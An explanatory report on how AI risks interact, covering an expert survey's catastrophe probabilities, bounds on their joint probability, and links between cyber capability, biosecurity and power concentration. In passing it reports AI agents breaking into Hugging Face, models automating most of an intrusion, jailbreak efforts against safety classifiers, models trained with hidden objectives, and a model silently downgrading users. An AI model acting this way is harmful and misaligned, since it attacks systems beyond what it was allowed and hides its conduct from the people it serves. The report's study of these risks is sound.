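Defenders also point to confusion over words such as "privacy". In the 2025 version of their paper, Slattery and colleagues hoped that the repository would reduce "illusory disagreements" of this kind. They wrote that it wouldn't settle real disagreements but might make them easier to manage.

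Shared definitions matter for studying interactions because a claim about how one risk affects another contains at least two terms that people can interpret differently. Suppose two experts disagree about whether AI cyberattacks make power concentration more likely. One takes "power concentration" to mean a few companies dominating the market, and the other takes it to mean a group seizing control of a government. They could give opposite answers while agreeing about every fact. If they shared definitions, they could at least find out whether they disagreed about causes.

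It is harder to say how much a shared vocabulary helps in practice. Slattery and colleagues concede that its effects can be subtle, and they don't measure them. The repository also standardises only the categories. Its entries keep their sources' wording, which is why Galdon Clavell and colleagues found the same idea listed more than once.

### Too many links to study

The practical objection to studying interactions is that there are so many. The 276 pairs of subdomains become 552 links if direction matters, since cyberattacks might affect power concentration differently than power concentration affects cyberattacks. The 24 subdomains also form 2,024 groups of three, and more than 16 million groups of two or more.

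At ten minutes per link, an expert would need 92 hours to judge all 552, before considering any group of three. Incident data wouldn't help much. Even if each of the roughly 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker showed exactly one link, and the incidents were spread evenly, there would be only about three per link. But many incidents probably show none, and the rest would cluster around familiar harms such as fraud, so expert opinion would be the only evidence for most links.

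Critics can reply that few of the links are likely to matter. People who model single risks already have to be selective. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) says that "not all scenarios can or need to be modeled" and describes how to choose among possible cyberattacks. Modellers consider what has happened before and what is plausible, which AI capabilities would affect the risk most, and whether AI makes something newly possible. They then check their choices with cybersecurity experts. A similar procedure could cut 552 links to a manageable number.

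The task is also smaller for someone responsible for only one subdomain. A person managing the risk of cyberattacks, for example, would need to consider 23 links into that subdomain and 23 out of it. At ten minutes each, the 46 links would take less than eight hours.

But deciding which links to ignore is a judgement about interactions. If a team keeps 10% of the 552 links, it has judged about 497 others too weak to matter, perhaps without recording why. Past incidents are a poor guide to links that depend on new capabilities, so a team that relied on incidents alone could discard the links that critics worry about most. A team that assesses links one at a time may also discard one that seems unimportant by itself but connects two important ones.

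The arithmetic is therefore a good argument against trying to measure all 552 links, but it gives little reason to ignore interactions altogether. Ignoring them would mean treating every link as negligible, and nobody has the data to support that either.

### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository leaves out interactions between risks, and critics need names for the risks they want to connect. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, sorted problems into six clusters before modeling how the clusters affect one another. Both sides can also accept that a list of risks doesn't replace a model of their interactions, but three questions remain in dispute.

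1. Does scoring risks separately mislead people about the total risk?
2. Are the links between risks real and large?
3. Can any method estimate the links well enough to act on?

Whether total risk equals the sum of separate risks depends partly on what people are adding. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the two can be equal. Suppose two risks each have an expected loss of $10 million when analysts study them in isolation, but the first makes the second more likely and raises its expected loss to $14 million. Adding the two isolated figures gives $20 million, which is too low. Adding $10 million and $14 million gives the correct total of $24 million, so separate scores can work if each already accounts for the other risk. However, expected losses alone don't show how probable a particular catastrophe is.

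The same paper warns against assuming that interactions always make things worse, since institutions can absorb or contain a disruption. It also notes that cyber incidents, economic shocks and military errors all happen without advanced AI. Anyone claiming that AI strengthens the links between them must therefore show what AI changes in a specified setting. Defenders of separate categories can reasonably ask for that evidence for each link, though critics have a fair reply that few people will collect it while the forms have no place for it.

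How good an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. A rough judgement that cyberattacks could worsen a biological risk may be enough reason for two teams to review each other's plans. Delaying a model's release would require much better evidence, but the two experts in the MIT pilot agreed only weakly even on the severity of past incidents.

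## What separate estimates leave unknown about combined risk

Whether separate scores mislead people about total risk is partly a matter of arithmetic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) provides figures for the calculation. It reports a large *Delphi study*, a survey in rounds in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The experts judged the 24 subdomains of the MIT taxonomy one at a time.

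Each judgement produced a *marginal probability*, the probability of one outcome whatever happens to the others. Someone preparing for AI disasters would also want to know the *joint probability*, the probability that two or more outcomes all occur. Experts can't work it out from marginal probabilities alone, however carefully they estimate them. If two disasters each have a 20% chance of happening, the chance of both could be anywhere from 0%, if they never happen together, to 20%, if they always do.

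### The survey and its headline figures

The research team, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions to qualify. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the panels ranged from 34 people for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

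In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add their reasons. In October and again in November, they saw how the others had answered, read anonymous comments, and could change their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to late 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments carry on as they are, without adding new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

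These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval | Experts on the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 120 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 84 |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 80 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 68 |
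| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 71 |

The intervals indicate how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, but not how far the experts might be from the truth.

Average severity also reflects lesser harms, so the five do not exactly match the most likely catastrophes. The probability of catastrophe from AI systems that pursue their own goals is about 17%, well above the figure for false information. Eighteen of the 24 risks have a probability of at least 10%.

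### What the researchers caution

Saeri and colleagues warn readers not to take the figure of 18 risks to mean that at least one catastrophe is highly probable. They write that "this joint probability was not assessed" and that catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated. The warning is in a footnote, and the main takeaways on the project's website, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the figure without the warning.

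The omission matters because readers who assume the risks are independent could infer an alarmingly high combined risk. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but it would be 10% if the 18 catastrophes could only happen all together. The survey's estimates don't show how the risks are related, so they only set a minimum for the combined risk of 21.5%, the probability for dangerous capabilities alone.

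The researchers also acknowledge that some risks in the taxonomy interact, such as disinformation and declining trust in institutions. They say that it "forced distinct labels" on such risks.

The labels for weapons and dangerous capabilities also overlap. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helped someone make a bioweapon could fit both. Yet they say in their supplement that they chose the taxonomy partly because its categories were meant to be mutually exclusive, and that experts needed to rate clearly distinct risks.

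### How much the combined risk could vary

The calculations from here on are illustrations. They use the survey's figures, but the researchers didn't make them, and the results aren't forecasts.

The simplest assumption is that the five risks are independent, meaning that learning one catastrophe had happened wouldn't change the estimated chance of another. The chance of avoiding all five is then the product of the chances of avoiding each: 0.785 × 0.790 × 0.820 × 0.834 × 0.872, or about 37%, which leaves about a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe.

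To see what happens without that assumption, imagine 1,000 possible futures that match the experts' estimates. Dangerous capabilities cause a catastrophe in 215 of them, weapons and cyberattacks in 210, power concentration in 180, competitive dynamics in 166, and false information in 128. The survey gives the size of each group of futures but not how much the groups overlap.

If all the smaller groups fall inside the largest, 215 futures contain a catastrophe. If no two groups overlap, 899 do (215 + 210 + 180 + 166 + 128). The chance of at least one catastrophe could therefore be anywhere from 21.5% to 89.9%.

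The chance of all five catastrophes is even less certain. If they are independent, it is the product of the five probabilities, about 0.02%. But it could be as high as 12.8%, because all 128 futures with a catastrophe from false information could also contain the other four. It can't be higher, because the other 872 futures lack that catastrophe. Assuming independence could therefore make the estimate for all five more than 700 times too low, but the estimate for at least one at most about three times too high.

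If the two risks were independent, a catastrophe from weapons or cyberattacks and another from power concentration would both happen in 3.8% of futures (0.210 × 0.180). Without that assumption, the figure could be anything from 0% to 18%. The minimum is zero because two events must overlap only if their probabilities add up to more than 100%, and these add up to 39%.

Mathematicians call these limits Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, who derived them in 1935. They are the narrowest limits that follow from marginal probabilities alone, so narrowing them further requires information about how the risks are related.

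The benefit of safeguards is uncertain for the same reason. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, the experts lowered their estimates of the probability of catastrophe to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks and to 11% for power concentration. If the two risks are independent, the chance of both falls from 3.8% to 1.3%, a reduction of about two-thirds. If they overlap as much as possible, it falls from 18% to 11%, a reduction of about two-fifths. Both calculations assume that the safeguards don't change how the two risks are related.

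### Fewer disasters or worse ones

There are good reasons to expect some positive dependence, meaning that one catastrophe makes another more likely, or at least is evidence that another is more likely. Saeri and colleagues note that a single AI model can enable cyberattacks, generate disinformation and speed up weapons development. A safeguard on that model could reduce all these risks, so its failure could raise them all. Network methods can calculate the effect of a common cause like this.

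Some dependence could be negative. One expert in the survey argued that AI developers have an interest in avoiding their own Three Mile Island, the 1979 nuclear accident in Pennsylvania, because the public and regulators would turn against them. If an early AI disaster led to much stricter rules, later disasters might become less likely. Positive dependence seems more likely overall, but the survey does not measure it.

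It is tempting to think that positive dependence must make everything worse. With the marginal probabilities fixed, though, it lowers the chance that anything goes wrong and raises the chance that a great deal goes wrong at once. The table compares three ways in which the same five catastrophes could be related:

| Outcome by 2030 | Never together | Independent | Greatest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
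| No catastrophe | 10.1% | 37.0% | 78.5% |
| Exactly one | 89.9% | 40.9% | 0.5% |
| Exactly two | 0% | 17.9% | 3.0% |
| Three or more | 0% | 4.3% | 18.0% |
| All five (included in the row above) | 0% | 0.02% | 12.8% |
| Average number of catastrophes | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The average number of catastrophes is the same in every column because it is the sum of the five probabilities. When catastrophes occur together in the same futures, more futures have none. The chance of two or more is about 22% under independence and 21% with the greatest overlap, so the large difference appears only at three or more.

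Whether a planner should prefer one column to another depends on how the harms add up. If five catastrophes do five times the damage of one, the average damage is the same in each column. But a country that can cope with one disaster may be unable to cope with three, since all three would draw on the same hospitals, officials and emergency funds. In that case, the column with the best chance of avoiding disaster could also have the highest average damage.

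Separate scores are enough to calculate the average number of catastrophes, which supports their defenders in the dispute about totals. As with expected losses, this average is correct only if each score already accounts for the other risks. We can't tell from the scores whether the catastrophes would come singly or in clusters, which supports the critics.

### Did the experts already count the interactions?

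The written comments suggest that some experts counted the harms a risk causes through other risks, and others didn't. In a selection of comments that Saeri and colleagues published with the paper, one expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it directly causes other harms, such as unsafe deployment. Another gave lack of transparency a low score because its harms belonged under the risks that follow from it. Scoring every risk the first way could count the same disaster twice, under its cause and under its immediate source. Scoring every risk the second way would count the disaster once but make its causes look harmless.

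The estimates for competitive dynamics are especially hard to interpret. One expert called it "upstream" of many other risks, and another raised their scores after deciding that severe harms could often result from companies cutting corners on safety. A race between companies doesn't kill anyone by itself, so a catastrophe from competition will usually also be a catastrophe from something else, such as a cyberattack or an AI system that escapes control. It therefore makes little sense to treat competitive dynamics as independent of the other four risks, even though the taxonomy lists it separately.

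Even an estimate for a single risk can depend on an unstated judgement about other risks. An expert on toxic content thought it was unlikely to cause a catastrophe without "compounding factors" such as widespread institutional collapse. To give a probability, that expert had to consider how likely such a collapse was and how much toxic content would add to it, but the form recorded only the final number.

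The experts were thinking about interactions, and they explained some of their reasoning in comments. One was most worried about three risks in combination, and imagined the largest AI companies gaining power from their data and selling that data to a government that used it for surveillance. The comment shows how the risks might be connected, but not how likely the expert thought the whole sequence was.

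### What the arithmetic cannot show

Overlapping categories make a joint probability hard to interpret even when the calculation is correct. Suppose that every catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks also counted as one from dangerous capabilities. The chance of at least one of the two would be 21.5%, compared with 38% if they were independent. The chance of both would be 21%, but that figure would refer to single disasters counted in both categories, such as one engineered pandemic, and wouldn't show whether one disaster leads to another.

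The experts may also have had different kinds of catastrophe in mind. One used a threshold of $20 billion a year, apparently the $100 billion limit spread over five years, and judged that cyberattacks involving AI had already passed it. Another pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would count as a catastrophe, even if society benefited overall. A steady loss from cybercrime and a sudden attack on a power grid can both count as catastrophes, but they would probably affect other risks quite differently. The joint probability covers everything up to 2030, so two catastrophes four years apart could count as occurring together.

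Different people also rated different risks. The panel for weapons and cyberattacks had 84 members and the panel for power concentration had 80, but some people may have belonged to only one. Combining the averages may therefore produce a set of beliefs that no individual expert holds.

Restricting the analysis to people who rated both risks would solve only part of this. Experts who gave one risk a high score might tend to give the other a high score too, but that would be a correlation between opinions, perhaps because some people are generally more pessimistic. It wouldn't show that any of them expected one catastrophe to make the other more likely.

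Averaging can create dependence that no expert believes in. Suppose every expert on a panel considers two risks independent, but half give each risk a 30% chance and the other half give each a 10% chance. The average is 20% for each risk, and multiplying the averages gives a 4% chance of both. But the first half of the panel puts the chance of both at 9% and the second half puts it at 1%, which averages 5%. The extra percentage point comes entirely from disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

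Finally, the probabilities describe what experts believe, not how often catastrophes occur. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. If the true probabilities are lower, the maximum chance of all five catastrophes is lower too, since it can't exceed the smallest of the five probabilities. The Fréchet bounds cover any relation between the risks but don't account for errors in the individual probabilities.

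### The question that would narrow the range

The most useful addition to the survey would be a *conditional probability*, the probability of one outcome given that another has happened. For example:

> Suppose that AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks cause a catastrophe by 2030. What is the probability that power concentration also causes one by then?

Multiplying the answer by the probability of the first catastrophe gives the chance of both. An answer of 18% would mean that the two were independent, because it matches the survey's estimate for power concentration, and the chance of both would be 3.8%. An answer of 50% would raise the chance of both to 10.5% (0.50 × 0.210), and the chance of at least one would be 28.5%. Even a rough answer, such as 30% to 60%, would narrow the possible range for the chance of both from 0% to 18% down to 6.3% to 12.6%.

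The question also provides a check on the other answers. Any reply above 86% would contradict the survey's figures, because it would put the chance of both catastrophes above the 18% chance of a catastrophe from power concentration. An expert who accepted both marginal probabilities and answered 50% should answer about 58% when asked the question in reverse (0.105 ÷ 0.180). A very different reply would suggest that the expert had misunderstood a question or hadn't thought the relation through.

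The five headline risks form ten pairs, so ten such questions would cover them all. If the answers implied that every pair was independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would have to lie between about 58% and 75%, instead of between 21.5% and 89.9%. It might still not be exactly 63%, because groups of three or more risks could be related in ways that the pairs don't reveal.

These limits come from correcting for double counting. Adding the five probabilities gives 89.9%, but this counts a future with two catastrophes twice. Subtracting the probabilities of all ten pairs removes at least as much as it should, which gives the minimum of 58%. Subtracting only the four pairs that include dangerous capabilities never removes too much, which gives the maximum of 75%.

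Ten questions are manageable, but the full taxonomy has 276 pairs. It would take less work to ask experts for the probability that at least one of the 24 risks causes a catastrophe. Every expert in the survey already considered the whole list when naming their three greatest concerns, so this question wouldn't require a new format. The answers would replace the widest range with an estimate, but they wouldn't identify which risks were related.

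The conditional questions would have to go to people who know about both risks in a pair, and such people may be scarce. An answer of 50% also would not show whether cyberattacks enable power concentration or the two have a common cause, such as weak regulation. The researchers could separate these explanations by asking how likely the catastrophe from power concentration would be if defenders had blocked the attack but nothing else had changed. If the probability stayed at 50%, stopping cyberattacks would do little to prevent that catastrophe, even if the two often occurred together. Like this question, cross-impact analysis relies on experts' judgements of how one thing influences another.

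## How cyber capability, power concentration and biosecurity affect one another

To say how likely one catastrophe would make another, an expert needs some idea of how the first would lead to the second. Cyber capability, biological risk and power concentration have six links between them, because each can affect the other two. The evidence for the links is uneven, and three labels help to keep track of it:

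- *Documented*: someone has observed the effect.
- *Inferred*: there is evidence for the separate steps, but not for the whole sequence.
- *Conjectural*: at least one important step rests on reasoning alone.

### What AI can already do in cyberattacks and biology

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that AI helps people discover weaknesses in software. In a competition organised by DARPA, a US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the weaknesses that the organisers had planted and some others. In November 2025, an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. But there were no reports of a general-purpose AI system carrying out a complete attack in the real world, and systems often lost track of what they were doing during long attacks.

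In April 2026, Anthropic did not make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a program exploiting a known weakness in the core of Windows. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

It is harder to say how much AI has increased the number of attacks. Bengio and colleagues point out that a rise in reported attacks could also come from better detection.

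In biology, the most striking results come from tests of knowledge. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. Across eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

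These were computer tasks, but making a weapon also takes equipment, regulated materials and practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) notes that earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work were rare, and were short or had at most ten participants. The evidence that AI gives novices useful knowledge is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it enables them to carry out an attack.

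Cyber and biological risk can also rise together without either causing the other, because a new model version can be more capable in both areas. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes one class of models as the company's most capable for both cybersecurity and biology research. Between versions 5.1 and 5.2, the score on one cybersecurity test rose from 61.7% to 76.3%, and the score on a protein design test rose from 79.1% to 85.1%.

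### Cyberattacks and biological risk

Cyber capability could increase biological risk most directly by helping someone steal an AI model. Developers use *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests, to stop a model from answering them. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has classifiers, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, for vetted users. A thief who copied the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without any classifiers.

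The theft would also be hard to reverse. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody has solved how to verify that someone has deleted a copy. A thief who stole data on pathogens might also be able to undo one safeguard, which is to leave such data out of a model's training.

Each step is plausible, but the link from theft to biological harm is an inference. The news site VKTR ran a headline that an unauthorised group had reportedly accessed Anthropic's most dangerous AI days after its launch. If the group used the model through Anthropic's servers, the company could cut off its access, which it couldn't do if the group had stolen the weights.

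Theft adds less to biological risk where dangerous tools are already freely available. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that rated 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. So about 14% of the leading tools had high potential for misuse and could be obtained without a break-in. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Cyber capability can also protect biological data, since laboratories can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks. Overall, cyber capability probably raises biological risk, but by an unknown amount.

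Biological risk could affect cyber risk in turn, but the evidence is much thinner. We can only conjecture that a severe epidemic might leave too few healthy staff to defend computer networks, and that an attack on a hospital's systems would do more damage while its wards were full.

Precautions against biological misuse have more visibly helped to address cyber risk. Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. For Fable 5, it extended this work to hacking, with much broader coverage. In the company's tests, the new classifiers prevented the model from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, though nobody was trying to evade them.

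Another precaution might increase cyber risk. Anthropic keeps all requests to its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse, and hackers might want to steal this data. The company plans to let some customers keep the data on their own systems instead.

### Cyber operations as a route to power

A government could use AI to watch its population, spy on rivals or interfere with other people's AI systems. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) identifies surveillance and automated government as the ways states concentrate power through AI. In *Converging Risks*, the Federation of American Scientists says major powers are already building AI into intelligence, surveillance and cyber operations.

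This use is documented, but its effect on power is not. States had intelligence agencies long before AI, and if all the major powers adopt the same tools, none necessarily gains on the others, but all of them could still gain power over their citizens. An uneven advantage is more worrying. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists uneven access to advanced models among the main ways AI could empower one or a few actors.

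Tampering with a model's development is another possible route to control. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but Bengio and colleagues say nobody has established whether tampering would be feasible in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that anyone who claims permanent disempowerment must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The route from cyber capability to lasting control is still conjectural.

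Cyberattacks can also take power away from those who hold it. If a criminal group stole a restricted model, the model's owner would lose exclusive control of it, so power might become less concentrated while biological risk increased. If the thief were already a powerful state, power concentration and biological risk might both increase.

### How concentrated control affects cyber and biological risk

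When a few companies control the strongest models, they also control much of what outsiders can learn about those models. In *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, the blogger pgasawa objects that laboratories decide who can evaluate a model, when evaluators get access and how much of the evaluation becomes public. Cost also makes independent work harder. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) puts the full cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions of dollars and says universities are essentially shut out.

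The launch of Fable 5 showed why it matters who does the testing. Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal *jailbreak*, a method of getting around a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. They found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing, yet the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Without the institute, Anthropic might have been overconfident in its safeguards. But the company gave the institute access and published the finding, so concentrated control doesn't always prevent scrutiny.

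An AI model can harm the public even if it hasn't been released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. This doesn't show that secrecy caused the harm. Outside testers might have noticed the danger earlier, but they might also have missed it.

Secrecy is easier to justify in biology, because publishing the details of a test could help someone cause harm. Bengio and colleagues say some evaluations of biological and chemical risk go unpublished for this reason. Outsiders then can't check whether the tests were hard enough. Tight control can also slow people working on defences. When Fable 5 launched, it passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, even though some of them would have come from people developing treatments.

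Central control also has advantages for safety. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, strengthen a safeguard or block a user. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the model. The Federation of American Scientists draws a similar lesson from nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which have achieved good safety records through constant vigilance and learning from mistakes. These habits developed inside tightly controlled organisations and are harder to maintain when many separate groups have the technology.

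Concentrated control could therefore raise or lower either risk, depending on how well the few controllers behave and who can check on them. Both links are inferences.

### Restricting dangerous models to a few holders

If only a few organisations can use the most dangerous models, criminals have fewer chances to misuse them. But those organisations gain an advantage over everyone else, and somebody gains the power to choose them. Reducing cyber and biological risk in this way can increase power concentration, which makes it a case of offsetting. Anthropic's Mythos models are the clearest example so far:

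- *April 2026*: Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to a group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software.
- *9 June*: It released Fable 5 to the public, and Mythos 5 to the vetted group.
- *12 June*: The US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. To comply, Anthropic switched both off for everyone.
- *30 June*: The government lifted the order.
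- *Since then*: Anthropic has continued to restrict its newer Mythos models. Mythos 5.2 is available to security teams and life scientists who pass its verification programmes.

Anthropic gained influence over what its users could do. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes an early safeguard against *distillation*, which means training another model on a model's output. When Fable 5 detected a suspected attempt, it switched to a weaker model without telling the user. After researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible on 11 June. Distillation can spread dangerous capabilities and create competitors, so the safeguard served both public safety and Anthropic's commercial interests.

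The government gained even more direct control when it ordered access to Fable 5 suspended. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood the concern to be a narrow jailbreak that had revealed only minor software weaknesses. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

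The government attached conditions when it lifted the order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on procedures for future models. The government could reimpose the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). Some European lawmakers called Washington's ability to cut off access a "kill switch".

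It is documented that the restrictions changed who controlled access to the models, but it is less clear whether that change did harm. An elected government that can overrule a company may be a useful check on it. But the Stimson Center notes that the order followed a public dispute between the government and Anthropic over military uses of its models, and worries that officials could use safety rules to punish companies that defy them.

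The restrictions' effect on safety is also hard to measure, because attacks that never happened leave no record. The main argument for restrictions is that releases are hard to reverse. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that once malicious actors or the public have a powerful model's weights, preventing its use becomes very difficult. It therefore recommends better security for weights and controlled access for a limited set of users.

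Critics reply that restrictions may push people towards models that nobody monitors. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that limiting access to downloadable models may make their use less visible without reducing the risk in proportion. The Stimson Center adds that restrictions draw money and attention away from repairing vulnerable systems. It cites the Trump administration's proposal to cut $700 million from the US cybersecurity agency's 2027 budget. But the proposal may have had other causes, so it is weak evidence that the restrictions crowded out defence.

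Cost, as well as restrictions, limits who has access to the best models. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that these models are becoming more expensive to provide, so companies have less reason to serve every new customer or country. Frontier models would still be expensive to build and run without any safety restrictions, so restrictions explain only part of the gap between users and non-users.

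The gap matters most to people with no say in the decisions. The Wire, an Indian news site, notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that concentrated wealth could let a small group set public policy, and asks whether the proposed remedies would reduce that concentration or increase it. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes control over advanced models as a duopoly of the United States and China. It mentions an international committee similar to the nuclear inspection agency as one alternative, but says the political climate is unfavourable.

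*How long a restriction lasts*

The Stimson Center accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right. It cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the frontier. By that estimate, open models would match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027, after which restricting it would achieve little.

An example with invented numbers shows why the end date matters. Suppose a restriction prevents 10 units of harm a month until open models catch up after eight months, and the extra concentration of power causes 2 units of harm a month for as long as the restriction lasts. The restriction has a net benefit of 64 units (80 − 16) if it ends after eight months, but a net loss of 40 (80 − 120) if it lasts five years.

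Companies keep developing stronger models, each with new dangers to restrict. Restrictions may therefore bring new benefits with each model, and those meant to be temporary may become permanent in practice. Their harm may also grow over time if the people in control use their advantage to make themselves harder to replace.

*Keeping models inside the company*

The next step would be to stop releasing the strongest models at all. More than two dozen sources told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI had far more powerful models than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Employees were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Some insiders believed researchers could solve the safety problems, while others thought the companies should stop training new models.

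OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. It also said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. Neither company explained in its response who outside the company would oversee a powerful model that the public can't use.

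The options involve different mixtures of risk:

| Who can use the model | Misuse by outsiders | Who gains control | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | Hardest to prevent | Control spreads to anyone able to run it | No, because copies remain |
| Anyone, through the developer's servers | Depends on the safeguards | The developer decides what users may ask | Yes |
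| Vetted organisations | Depends on the vetting | The developer or government chooses who benefits | Yes |
| The developer's staff | Requires theft or an insider | The developer keeps the whole advantage | Yes, but outsiders may not know when it should |

Restricting a model to internal use would do the most to prevent misuse by the public, but it would also leave the fewest people able to notice abuse by the developer. It wouldn't protect anyone from a model that escaped its developer's control. According to *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), one of the main disagreements between AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers is how much central control is justified. Safety researchers worry more about misuse, while ethics researchers worry more about who holds power. The paper finds that technical answers are still missing.

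*Converging Risks* suggests a way to reduce the conflict. The Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying or restricting broad access to capabilities that favour attackers, but it also wants governments to have enough expertise to evaluate AI without relying entirely on companies' assurances. A company could do both by keeping a model from the public while giving independent testers full access. That would address secrecy, but not the economic or military advantage of the few who can use the model.

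### Connections to nuclear and military risk

The three risks also affect other dangers. For decades, governments have managed nuclear and chemical weapons through separate institutions and treaties. The Federation of American Scientists argues that AI weakens these divisions because the same tools can work in several fields and speed up events in all of them.

Military crises are the clearest example. If AI systems help interpret warnings and recommend responses, commanders may have less time to check whether a warning is false. A cyberattack that corrupted a warning could then cause much more damage than the same attack in a slower system. Each step is credible, but the full sequence from AI-assisted hacking to nuclear escalation is an inference.

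There is better evidence that a cyberattack can spread beyond its target. The NotPetya malware moved automatically through connected systems and caused widespread disruption far from where it began. It appeared before today's language models, so it doesn't show what AI has added to this risk.

The Federation of American Scientists also cautions that the three factors in its risk formula influence one another. For example, attackers adapt to new defences, so they may switch to another model when one is restricted. An estimate that ignores this would overstate the restriction's benefit.

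### Which links an assessment can include now

The evidence is good enough to include some of these links in a risk assessment, though not to put precise probabilities on them.

| Link | Likely effect | Evidence | What would strengthen or weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber capability to biological risk | Increase, through theft | Inferred | A confirmed theft, and laboratory tests comparing restricted models with free ones |
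| Biological risk to cyber risk | Unclear | Conjectural, apart from shared safeguards | Records of cyberattacks and response times during past epidemics |
| Cyber capability to power, through attacks and surveillance | Probably an increase | Use documented, lasting control conjectural | Tests of whether auditors can detect tampering, and cases where hacking changed who held power |
| Cyber and biological risk to power, through restrictions | Increase | Shift in control documented, resulting harm inferred | Data on who applied for access, who got it and when restrictions ended |
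| Power to cyber risk | Either direction | Inferred | Comparisons of the weaknesses that companies and independent testers find |
| Power to biological risk | Either direction | Inferred | Confidential outside checks of biological tests, and data on delays to defensive research |

The case for assessing how restrictions affect power is the strongest, because control shifted to both a company and a government in the Mythos episode. An assessment should now also include theft of a dangerous model. The probability of theft is uncertain, but the mechanism is simple and nobody could reliably reverse it. The effect of secrecy on cyber risk should be included too, since an outside body found something in the jailbreak tests that others had missed.

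Independent reviewers could be asked whether secrecy raises or lowers biological risk. The idea that cyber operations could secure lasting control is too speculative to score, but the potential severity of that outcome justifies further study. Assessing how an epidemic would affect cyber defence can wait until there is evidence.

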